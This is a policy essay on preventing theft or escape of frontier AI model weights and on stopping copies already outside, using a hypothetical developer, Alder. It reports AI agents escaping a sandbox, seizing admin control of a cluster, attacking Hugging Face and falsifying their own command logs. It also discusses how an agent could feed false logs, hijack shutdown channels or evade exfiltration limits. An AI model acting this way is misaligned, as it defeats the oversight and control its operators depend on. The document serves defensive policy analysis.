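*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would treat AI the way the United States treats nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Government agencies would have six months to publish AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse.

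This is a fixed-level duty whose level rises with the danger. The short proposal leaves the agencies to decide what each level requires, does not mention published weights, and describes penalties mainly for companies that supply AI to the military.

The rules it proposes copying combine several of the five duties. An American laboratory must register with the government to hold one of the most dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, and its staff must pass a federal security check. The laboratory must keep an inventory, and it may send samples only to other registered laboratories, with prior approval. If a sample goes missing, it must tell the authorities immediately. Holders of weapons-grade uranium need a licence, must account for their material by weight, and must defend it against an attacker whose strength the regulator describes in advance (the "design basis threat").

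A model's weights are more like a pathogen than uranium. Stolen uranium is missing from the stock, so weighing what remains can expose the theft. A scientist could take a drop from a vial of a pathogen and grow more from it, and a count of the vials would still be correct. Copying weights removes nothing at all. A developer can therefore use an inventory to track where its copies should be, but not to detect a theft. To do that, it has to record who reads the file and what leaves the network.

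The comparison also fails because companies and universities publish AI models, which millions of people use. Hardly anyone wants to give away Ebola samples or enriched uranium, so rules that confine them to licensed holders upset few people.

### How secure is secure enough?

A legislature that wants a fixed security level has to define it. The best-known scale comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by their people, time and money, and defined a security level for each. A site at a given level can probably stop attackers in the corresponding group.

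| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
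| 5 | Top-priority operations of the strongest states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. The table's figures date from 2024, before AI agents could find unknown software flaws and work through a company's network for days. An attacker with such agents can now do more with ten professionals and a million dollars than the table suggests.

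The EU Code uses part of this scale. It defines outside criminals as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which matches RAND's third group except for the currency. Every signatory has to include them in its Security Goal, so the Code in effect requires something like level 3 against outsiders.

Developers mostly describe their security as goals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and lists protecting model weights as a shared element. Usually, more dangerous capabilities trigger stronger security. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels. The 2025 version recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and level 4 for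 models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic was more specific about what it had already done, announcing in May 2025 protections meant to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states, which is roughly level 3.

It is much less clear how well any company would do against a real attack. Brundage and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' security claims are accurate. OpenAI did poorly in one of the few public tests, the July incident, when its agents gained administrator control of a research cluster from the inside. That is hard to reconcile with level 3 for that cluster, although OpenAI does not report that the agents reached any weights.

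### Slowing the file down

The size of the weights gives the developer an advantage that most victims of data theft don't have. A list of stolen passwords can leave a network in a second, while a large model takes hours even on a fast connection. If the developer limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, it can stretch those hours into weeks. For a file of 2 terabytes, somewhat larger than Kimi K3:

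- At 50 megabytes a second, the transfer takes 2,000,000 ÷ 50 = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.
- At 1 megabyte a second, it takes 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

In the first case, a thief who starts in the evening has the whole file by morning, but in the second the developer has more than three weeks to notice the theft. OpenAI's monitoring took 11 days to raise the alarm in July 2026. In that time, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second could have taken just under half of a 2-terabyte file, which is not enough to run the model.

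One megabyte a second carries about 160,000 words of text, so staff on a research cluster who only need to read results would hardly notice the limit. A popular chat service sends far more text and would need a higher limit. The limit has to apply to the total leaving the protected machines. Otherwise a thief could open 50 connections, each slow enough to look harmless, and finish copying the weights in 11 hours. Hiding the weights inside ordinary-looking answers would not help the thief, because those bytes count towards the total too.

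Rate limits are less useful for small models. A model with 27 billion weights, stored as compactly as Kimi K3's, would take up about 15 gigabytes and could be copied out in around four hours at 1 megabyte a second. Rate limits also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which is why the EU Code includes rules on removable media and inspections of data centres for unauthorised devices. But they work against both a thief and a model trying to escape, so a developer can impose them without knowing which threat it will face. Anthropic's May 2025 protections included limits of this kind.

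### Spies, victims and small companies

Some critics reject any duty to keep out the best attackers because they think nobody can. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written while SB 1047 was awaiting the governor's decision, argues that software and people will always have weaknesses, so a patient attacker gets in eventually. It adds that attackers could get in through the auditor the bill required, since staff would open an attachment from their own auditor. It also objects that after a breach the developer would face heavy penalties, while licence terms would protect the security company whose product had failed.

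One reader replied that the bill required protections appropriate to the risk and did not make developers strictly liable for what attackers did. Another said a laboratory would be fined for failing to install protections, not for being hacked. Both read the text correctly, and the final version made this clearer by adding the word "reasonable". The post's author answered that after a break-in, investigators would almost certainly blame the laboratory. This worry is harder to dismiss, because precautions that failed tend to look inadequate afterwards.

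The objection is much stronger against a ban on any escape, or against a rule that required level 5 of every developer. Nuclear regulation offers an answer. American rules do not require the operator of a nuclear power plant to build defences against an attack by an enemy state. That defence is the government's job. An AI law could similarly require level 3 or 4 from the developer and make the government responsible for helping with the rest. *After Mythos* (2026), a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that the National Security Agency should offer voluntary threat detection to sites that hold frontier weights. The forum post's author doubted that the agency could help private companies at all, but IAPS describes this as extending an existing partnership model.

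A related complaint is that the rule punishes the victim of a crime. The law does this fairly often when the victim was looking after something dangerous to others. A pharmacy that leaves its opioids in an unlocked cupboard can lose its licence after a burglary, and the burglar still goes to prison. SB 1047 treated weights in a similar way. It covered harms only if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had caused or materially enabled them, so a theft made possible by careless storage could still count against the developer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the Attorney General could get a fine only if the developer had failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused or materially enabled critical harm. Otherwise a court could only order the company to change its conduct.

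Guards, encrypted hardware and a round-the-clock security team cost much the same whether a company has 100 customers or 100 million, so strict rules weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. The EU Code limits this burden in two ways. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to comply, according to the statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's safety part. The Code also exempts models weaker than a public one from the security duty. The drafters wanted simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, but their example is relief from some reporting.

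The drafters worried that this would not last. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and their statement cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. If the Commission does not update the threshold, small companies with unremarkable models will have to pay for security meant for the most dangerous ones. But it would be odd to protect a dangerous model less because its owner is small or poor, since thieves want the file regardless of the company's size.

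### The dispute over published weights

A prevention duty could easily become a ban on publishing weights. If the law forbade any copy from leaving the developer's control, Moonshot would have broken it by putting Kimi K3 online, and so would every university that has shared a large enough model. SB 1047's sponsors spent months removing the same effect from the bill's shutdown clause, and a badly worded prevention duty would bring it back.

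Supporters of open weights have good reasons to object. A hospital can run a published model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a company can keep using it when the developer raises prices or withdraws its service. Researchers can examine and change the model. Defenders benefit too, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July attack. They also argue that if only a few companies may hold the best models, those companies and their governments decide who gets to use them.

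Critics of open weights point out that publication can't be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability only after release can't add a filter to other people's copies, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune away the model's refusals. The House of Commons committee describes open-weight models, which increasingly come from Chinese developers, as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among its ten gaps. It notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach, so a British ban would mostly affect British developers.

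Much of the disagreement is about what a particular release adds. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, releasing another changes little, and the EU Code's exemption for weaker models follows this logic. If a model is the first that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the benefits to hospitals and researchers are unlikely to outweigh the risk, and the developer can't take the model back if it judged wrongly. Most releases fall between these cases, and people who agree about the facts can still disagree about how much uncertainty to accept.

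A prevention duty can cover only weights that leave without the developer's permission, while a separate rule governs when the developer may give permission. SB 1047 took this approach. Its cybersecurity clause dealt with theft, and another clause prohibited developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under such a law, a developer is accountable for its security if it loses a copy and for its decision if it releases one.

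The law should count a model as released only if someone with authority gave permission in advance and in writing. If permission could come afterwards, a developer that discovered a theft could announce that it had decided to publish the model, and the stolen copy would count as released. Requiring authority means that an employee who uploads the file without permission has not released it. Permission should also name the recipient, so that permission to give a model to one customer does not cover a later leak. In 2024, Mistral willingly gave a model to a customer, whose employee then leaked it without permission.

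### Agents that never leave

A developer could obey even the strictest duty to prevent escape and still have its AI break into a hospital. A duty limited to weights would not have applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models apparently never left the company's computers. A shutdown duty is meant for attacks like this one, which the developer can end with a command.

A broader duty could require developers to restrict what a model does as well as where its weights go. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes during research and close monitoring of models that staff use internally. Such measures are worth requiring, but the July agents got out of a sandbox. Developers also need a way to stop their models when containment fails, and they will usually have only minutes or hours to use it.

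Being able to stop a model also helps prevent its weights from escaping. If an agent at Alder's Site 1 starts sending out the weights at 1 megabyte a second, Alder may have weeks to notice and stop the agent. But the agent will probably have started an ordinary copying program, which keeps sending the file after the model stops. Alder's engineers would also have to cut the outgoing connection before the whole file had been sent.

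## Who else could stop a copy that is already outside?

If the whole file of weights gets out before Alder cuts the connection, Alder can no longer shut that copy down. But the copy does nothing until someone runs it on accelerators, which need a building and electricity, and it cannot attack anyone without a network connection. The thief has rented a server. The company that rents it out could switch it off in a minute, and the owner of the building could unplug it, but neither knows what the server is doing.

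### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

In their Brown University paper, Colgan and colleagues ask how American authorities could stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. They order the possible responses from the most precise to the bluntest and costliest, which is cutting the electricity. Each response can fail for a different reason. The last column of the table applies the responses to Alder's stolen copy.

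| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail | Alder's stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or whoever deployed the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Alder sees nothing, because the copy sends it no traffic |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials, voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about | The cloud company can do this once it knows which customer to cut off |
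| 3. Shut the model down | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control | No effect |
| 4. Shut the facility down | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Works once someone has found the building |
| 5. Force a disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested | Ends the attacks, but the copy can keep running inside |
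| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent has computers abroad | Works when the backup runs out, and takes the neighbours down too |

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses step 3, which never works on a lost copy. Colgan and colleagues argue more generally that current proposals specify who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision.

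The steps should not be treated as independent safeguards, because a capable agent could cause several of them to fail at once. It could feed its operators false logs, take over the computers through which a shutdown order has to travel, or persuade the people in charge that nothing is wrong. Four independent safeguards, each with a one in ten chance of failing, would all fail together once in 10,000 times, but the chance would be higher if one agent could cause several of the failures.

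An escaped copy needs electricity to run, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both lawfully and quickly. Officials would first have to find the site. Even then, cutting the grid connection might not shut it down, because data centres install batteries and generators to survive losing the grid. On-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from it. The legal authority is also uncertain, so if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is a court order.

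The finding applies to a moderately dangerous system that acts on its own and runs on hardware that officials can identify. In a national catastrophe, they might ignore the legal obstacles. If a human thief runs the copy, officials at least have a person to arrest.

In a footnote, the Brown paper adds a more serious caveat, that its whole analysis assumes the agent cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else, and some agents seem able to. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down probably won't work. A one-gigabit connection that needs a few hours to transfer Kimi K3 could transfer a model with 27 billion weights in about two minutes. An order that takes a day could come too late for either, although Kimi K3 would also have to find a second server with eight accelerators.

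### Cloud companies and data centres

A cloud company owns its servers and rents out time on them, so it can end a customer's session remotely. A colocation company rents out space, power and a network connection to customers who bring their own machines. It can't log in to those machines, but it can cut the cable or the power to a single rack. Both methods are far more precise than cutting off a neighbourhood, and neither needs a new law if the customer's contract forbids illegal use.

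But the host has to be convinced that a request to shut down a copy is genuine. Cutting off the wrong customer could bring a lawsuit, and a competitor could easily invent a story about a stolen AI model. A court order would protect the host, and so would a law that gave hosts duties of their own.

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to record their customers' identities and payment details, keep logs of who connected and when, and be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. But these duties would have applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and Alder's thief needs only one server. The bill also counted only clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of accelerators. Smaller hosts, where a thief would probably feel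 safer, would have had none of these duties. Legislators wrote the clause with customers who might build a dangerous model in mind, and it would rarely have caught a customer who had stolen one.

In May 2026, Alex Sobel and other British MPs proposed an amendment that would have let the government take the power to order emergency shutdowns of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these rules would be a crime. After a shutdown, the minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and where the government had stepped in to enforce the rules, an operator could ask the High Court to cancel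 its demands or order compensation. The amendment comes much closer than the American bill to providing for how a shutdown would happen.

The amendment's definition of an emergency seems to leave out lost copies. The danger has to come from an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre", and "used or deployed" means made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers of essential services. A thief who runs a stolen model in secret makes it available to nobody. The minister could therefore stop a popular chatbot but perhaps not a stolen copy running in the same data centre. A government lawyer could reply that the "AI system" is the model itself, and that Alder offers the same model to millions. That argument might persuade a court, but it would not cover a model stolen before its release. Deleting the definition of "used or deployed" would fix the problem.

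Sobel had support from several parties. The campaign group ControlAI described working with Sobel on the proposal in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In the Commons debate on 16 June, Sobel argued that the government can regulate data centres because they are in Britain, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

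The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports the Cabinet Office's explanation that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". Blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available abroad or somebody else developed it there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sympathised with the decision. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports his view that one country's switch would not work without the cooperation of AI providers and the whole infrastructure.

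This is a good argument against expecting much from cutting off British users, but a weaker one against a power over machines in Britain. If a stolen copy in a London data centre is attacking hospitals, switching off that server ends its part in the attack, even if other copies are running elsewhere. The thief could start again from another country, but that takes time, and the seized server might hold evidence of where the thief is.

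The government has since sought different powers through its own amendment, tabled on 19 October. The amendment is meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece by Smith (2026), describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions. Neither account describes a power to shut down a machine. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

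### Chips that need a renewable licence

AI chips could also be built to stop by themselves. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that manufacturers add controls of this general kind. James Petrie worked out a version called offline licensing in the same year. The chip's built-in software lets it run only with a valid licence, a small file that carries a regulator's digital signature and covers a limited amount of use. When the licence runs out, the owner has to get another. The chip checks the signature itself, so it needs no internet connection. Petrie thought a software update might be enough to add the feature to some chips already on sale.

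Chip licences have the advantage of not requiring the host's cooperation. A regulator could let the licence lapse on chips in a country whose courts ignore it, or on chips that smugglers have sold to an unknown buyer. Cloud companies and judges can do little in either case.

Licensing is less suited to stopping a single lost copy, because the regulator has to know which chips are running it or else refuse licences to everyone. The copy also keeps running until the current licence expires, which takes 15 days on average if licences last 30 days and investigators find the copy at a random moment in that period. Shorter licences would cut the delay, but then a fault at the licensing office could soon stop every hospital and bank that relies on these chips.

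Petrie accepted that someone with the right equipment could tamper with a chip and get round the software, but argued that doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be hard. That would be an obstacle to training a large model, which takes thousands of chips, but a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 needs only eight to run.

The main proposals of 2026 do not include licensed chips. The AI Kill Switch Act places duties on AI companies, not chip makers. The Chip Security Act, which U.S. senators introduced in 2025, is about checking the location of exported chips, which would help investigators but would not stop a chip from running. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, publicly opposed kill switches in its chips in August 2025 because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The British amendment would have let ministers require "technical infrastructure necessary for compliance"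 in data centres. That wording is broad enough to include licensed chips, although nothing suggests the sponsors had them in mind.

### Courts and the removal of malicious software

Police have already deleted harmful software from thousands of computers that belonged neither to them nor to the people who wrote it. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used the program to control and steal from other people's Windows computers. The owners typically did not know their computers were infected, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers.

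The legal basis was nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. An American judge can normally authorise searches only within one district. Since 2016, however, the rule on federal warrants has allowed a judge to authorise remote access to computers elsewhere if someone has used technology to hide the computers' location, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. A warrant lets officials enter a stranger's computer and delete a file, which Alder may not do.

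The operation was possible because computers infected with PlugX took orders from a server and the program included a command to delete itself. The French security company Sekoia discovered the server in September 2023. French police controlled it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The FBI tested the command to make sure that it did no harm, then used it to remove PlugX from one computer after another.

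The PlugX case is a useful legal precedent because it shows that judges will approve large-scale remote deletion, but it also shows that such an operation can be slow. Eleven months passed between Sekoia's discovery and the first warrant in August 2024, and the last warrant expired in January 2025. An FBI official told The Record that agents had spent months identifying the infected American machines. That pace would be too slow for a model attacking hospitals, though it was tolerable for a spying program that had been around since 2014.

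As with PlugX, a court authorised an operation in January 2024 that neutralised a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers controlled by Russian military intelligence, according to the Justice Department. No court is yet reported to have authorised the remote deletion of a stolen AI model, and the technique would not transfer directly because a file of weights has no built-in command to delete itself. If the thief's software accepts no outside orders, officials would have to break into the server by other means.

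In Alder's case, none of that should be necessary. If the thief has rented a server from an honest company, a judge can order the company to switch it off and keep the disks as evidence. Alder could also go to court itself under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which allows a federal judge, in extraordinary circumstances, to have stolen trade secrets seized without first telling the person who holds them. The PlugX method would matter more if the copy were running on many hacked machines whose owners didn't know about it.

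All of these orders depend on someone telling the judge which machine to stop, even in an emergency, when a judge can act on the same day.

### Is an AI copy easier or harder to find than PlugX?

A large model is harder to hide than a spying program. PlugX ran unnoticed on ordinary home computers, but a copy of Kimi K3 needs a specialised server. Under load, such a server draws more than ten kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles boiling continuously. In a spare room, it would be noisy and noticeably raise the electricity bill. Relatively few companies make, sell or rent out these servers, so investigators know where to start looking, which they didn't with home computers.

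These clues are much less useful inside a data centre, where thousands of similar servers draw similar amounts of power and many run large models for legitimate reasons. Hosting companies also generally promise not to look at what their customers are doing.

Knowing the customer's name may not help either. In the Brown paper's hypothetical case, a hacking agent at a mid-sized firm creates more accounts for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of them. A thief could use a shell company or a stolen identity.

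A lost copy also lacks the weakness that exposed PlugX. It doesn't need to contact a central server, so there may be none to find. Investigators would have to work backwards from the attacks. A hospital's logs might lead them to the machine running the harness, and that machine's traffic could lead them to the one that holds the weights. But if the thief has put the two machines in different countries, each step may need the help of a different police force.

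Copies of small models are even harder to trace, since a model that needs only one accelerator could run on a gaming computer. Copies of large models are the easiest to trace and are also likely to be the most dangerous, at least until hardware improves or smaller models catch up.

### What the developer can still contribute

Alder still knows more about the stolen copy than any host or police force does.

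An early warning is the most valuable help Alder can offer. Hugging Face had no early warning in July 2026. If Alder alerts the large cloud companies within hours of a theft, they can watch for a new customer who uploads a file the size of the stolen model and runs it on the right kind of server. A few days later, that customer is hard to pick out from the others.

If Alder also gives hosts a way to recognise its model, each host could check its own machines and report only matches, so Alder would never see other customers' data.

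The developer's engineers have also watched the model work, so they may be able to tell defenders what it does when it is stuck, which kinds of flaw it looks for first and how easily it gives up. An agent reads the files and error messages on the systems it breaks into, so defenders who know what confuses it could plant text there to slow it down. Defenders shouldn't rely on this knowledge, because the thief may have changed the copy's habits by fine-tuning it.

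### Copies abroad

A warrant from a Pennsylvania court covers only computers in the United States, so the 4,258 deletions were only the American part of the operation against PlugX. The program had also infected machines in Europe and Asia, and French police led the international operation. Cooperation worked because the governments involved all wanted the program gone. Removing Alder's stolen copy from a computer in France would not be very difficult either, once someone had found it, but the copy might survive for months in a country with slow courts or poor relations with Washington.

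The host's nationality can matter as much as the machine's location, because American courts can give American companies orders about what they do overseas. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said that U.S. law can compel American cloud companies to hand over data they hold in Britain. She put Amazon and Microsoft's share of the British public cloud market at 70 to 80 per cent. An order to hand over data is not an order to stop a server, but that share shows how much foreign hardware belongs to companies that American judges can reach. That reach is awkward for countries that worry about depending on foreign companies, though it would help if a lost copy were running on one of those companies' machines.

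According to Smith, Britain's new clause would extend the government's powers to foreign developers. That could improve their security before a theft, but it would not help afterwards, because foreign developers cannot stop a stolen copy any more than British ones can.

### Copies held by states

If a government has stolen the weights, or bought them from the thief, nearly every step on the ladder depends on that government. It owns the data centre or can give orders to its owner, it controls the power supply, and its courts will not help Alder. The PlugX operation cleaned the victims' computers but left the hackers in China, and the government that paid them, free to write another program. Other governments could respond to a theft with sanctions, negotiation or covert sabotage, but an AI law cannot order any of these.

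If the state also loses control of its copy, it might accept a warning or technical help from the developer it stole from, because a government that wants to use a model to spy on others does not want it attacking its own banks. The state would first have to admit the theft, at least in private.

The worst case is a copy that has spread to computers in many countries and that nobody controls. Stopping it might mean shutting down much of the internet, as Keating (2026) reported for Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI*. Michael Vermeer, of the research institute RAND, made a preliminary study of three ways to fight such a system: exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area, shutting down the whole internet, and releasing specialised AI programs against the rogue one. The pulse would wreck hospitals and power grids along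 with the AI, and could start a war. Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading and from attacking distant targets, but it would not delete any files, so copies saved on disks would still be there when the network came back.

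## How could an inspector check compliance?

Suppose Alder is under both a shutdown duty and a prevention duty, and has not yet noticed the theft. It tells an inspector that its switch works, its list of copies is complete, and no copy has left without permission. The inspector can test the switch in a day. Checking the list requires access to Alder's storage and records, and probably takes several weeks. No inspection can prove that no copy has left without permission, though a good one can justify much more confidence that none has.

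### Testing the switch

The best way to test the shutdown switch is to use it in a timed drill. At a time of their choosing, and without warning Alder's engineers, the inspector sends a stop order through the channel a real order would use and starts a clock. Throughout the drill, an ordinary customer account sends the model a short question every few seconds to show when the public service stops answering. The accelerators may keep working after that because Alder's staff use the model too, so the inspector also monitors the accelerators' power use. At the end, somebody tries to start a new instance to check whether it is blocked.

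An inspector could also run a drill to time the staff's response, planting a realistic alert on a Sunday night and checking whether anyone has paused the activity half an hour later. In September, OpenAI told 31 members of Congress about its 30-minute limit for checking an alert, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours after the alert to issue the first stop command.

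A full test cuts off everyone who pays for the service. A company that only just meets the AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million threshold earns about $57,000 an hour from its models, so a four-hour test would interrupt about $230,000 of sales. For a company with a hundred times the revenue, the figure would be about $23 million. Some customers will also have built the model into systems that should not stop, such as a hospital's records system, and the harm to them wouldn't appear in the developer's accounts.

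Testing one site at a time avoids most of this. Alder's engineers could move users from Site 1 to Site 2, time the shutdown of Site 1, and do the reverse a month later. Hardly any users would notice. But partial drills don't test what happens when both sites stop together. There is then nowhere to send the users, and the engineers may find that their own login system or repair tools depended on the model they just switched off. A reasonable schedule would combine frequent, unannounced partial drills with a rare full shutdown that Alder announces to customers weeks ahead.

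An inspector could get some of the missing evidence from real emergencies. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), so it responded to the export-control order of June 2026 by shutting down two models worldwide. An inspector could check the logs of such an event to see when each site and partner actually stopped running the models. This would cause customers no extra disruption, but an inspector would learn little this way about a developer that has never had an emergency.

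An inspector has to test a cloud partner's copy separately. On Amazon's Bedrock service, model companies cannot enter the accounts that hold their models, so a developer using such a service has only the partner's word that a copy has stopped. The inspector can buy an account from the partner and check that the model stops responding. Confirming that no instance is still running internally requires a right to inspect the partner, which the contract or the law has to provide. Stopping an old, little-used model in one region would test the partner's procedure with little disruption.

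The House bill's 30-day grace period for technical defects gives companies a small reason to run their own drills, since a company that finds a broken switch and fixes it promptly pays no penalty.

### Checking the list of copies

A working shutdown switch stops the copies that the developer knows about. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July kept running because it was missing from the list of copies, and no shutdown drill would have revealed it.

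A useful record has an entry for each copy, listing who made it, the machine that stores it, every account that has opened it, every move, and its deletion. The record needs to include deletions because engineers make many temporary copies, and when an entry has no matching file, an inspector needs to know whether someone erased the file or took it.

The inspector has to check the record in both directions. Choosing entries and looking for the files reveals missing copies. Choosing machines and looking for files that have no entry reveals unrecorded copies, which are the more dangerous error. Random sampling is good at detecting sloppy record-keeping but would probably miss a single hidden copy. If 1 per cent of Alder's machines held unlisted copies, checking 299 machines at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one machine in 10,000 held an unlisted copy,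 the same sample would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. To find a single hidden copy, the inspector has to use software to search every disk for files of roughly the right size and format, since a fine-tuned or compressed copy will not match the original exactly.

Nuclear sites have kept accounts of this kind for decades. At regular intervals the operator measures its stock and works out:

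material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never zero, because scales are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. In 2003 Japanese officials said that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had a shortfall of about 206 kilograms of plutonium after 25 years of operation, roughly 3 per cent of what it had handled. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. A long investigation found that much of the shortfall was waste and earlier overestimates.

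An inspector can count files exactly, but stealing a copy does not change the count, so the inspector has to account for each time the file was read. Suppose that Alder's storage system delivered the complete weights 412 times in a year. The inspector can match 409 of those deliveries to server logs of normal model loading, and two to backups. The remaining delivery is unexplained, but the inspector knows its date, its destination and the account that requested it. The inspector has to count bytes rather than complete deliveries, because a thief could read the file in pieces over several weeks. This check would not detect weights copied from a running server's memory or from a backup tape, so Alder has to guard and log those as well. IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras alongside accounting records for a similar reason.

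An important gap may not show up in a summary figure. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' traffic. Yet the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector checking a record of copies should therefore ask first which kinds it leaves out, such as test versions, backups and failed experiments, and then what percentage it covers.

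Broader access would make omissions harder to hide. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the sites and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on computer use. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same access would help inspectors check compliance with a shutdown duty. An engineer who moves a large model usually leaves a request, a message to a colleague and a spike in network traffic, and it is hard to remove all of them consistently.

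These checks do not cover the licensed customer. Alder can record that it delivered a copy, but after that the accuracy of the entry depends on what the customer reports.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy has left

An inspector can prove that a copy of the model has left the developer's control by finding a log of the transfer or the copy itself on someone else's server, but no single piece of evidence can prove that no copy has left. A clean log could mean that there was no theft, or that the thief avoided or edited the log. The most an inspector can do is search the places where a theft would probably have left a trace, and judge how strongly finding nothing there suggests that no theft occurred.

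Suppose that, before the audit, the inspector thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a copy left Alder during the year. The audit catches 90 per cent of departures and never raises a false alarm. It finds no departures.

- Chance that a copy left and the audit missed it: 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002
- Chance that nothing left: 0.98
- Chance that a copy left, given a clean audit: 0.002 ÷ (0.98 + 0.002) = about 0.2 per cent

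The clean audit has cut the risk to about a tenth of what it was. In Alder's case the audit would also be wrong, because the thief has the file, and the inspector would have no way to tell.

Now suppose that the thief is skilled enough to alter the logs, and that the audit catches only 40 per cent of such departures. The chance of a missed departure is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, so the chance that a copy has left after a clean audit is 0.012 ÷ 0.992, or about 1.2 per cent. The inspector signs the same report as before, but more than half of the original 2 per cent risk remains.

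Altered logs are a realistic problem. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands in the July incident. The falsifications affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. About 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing altogether because test machines had reset or stopped early.

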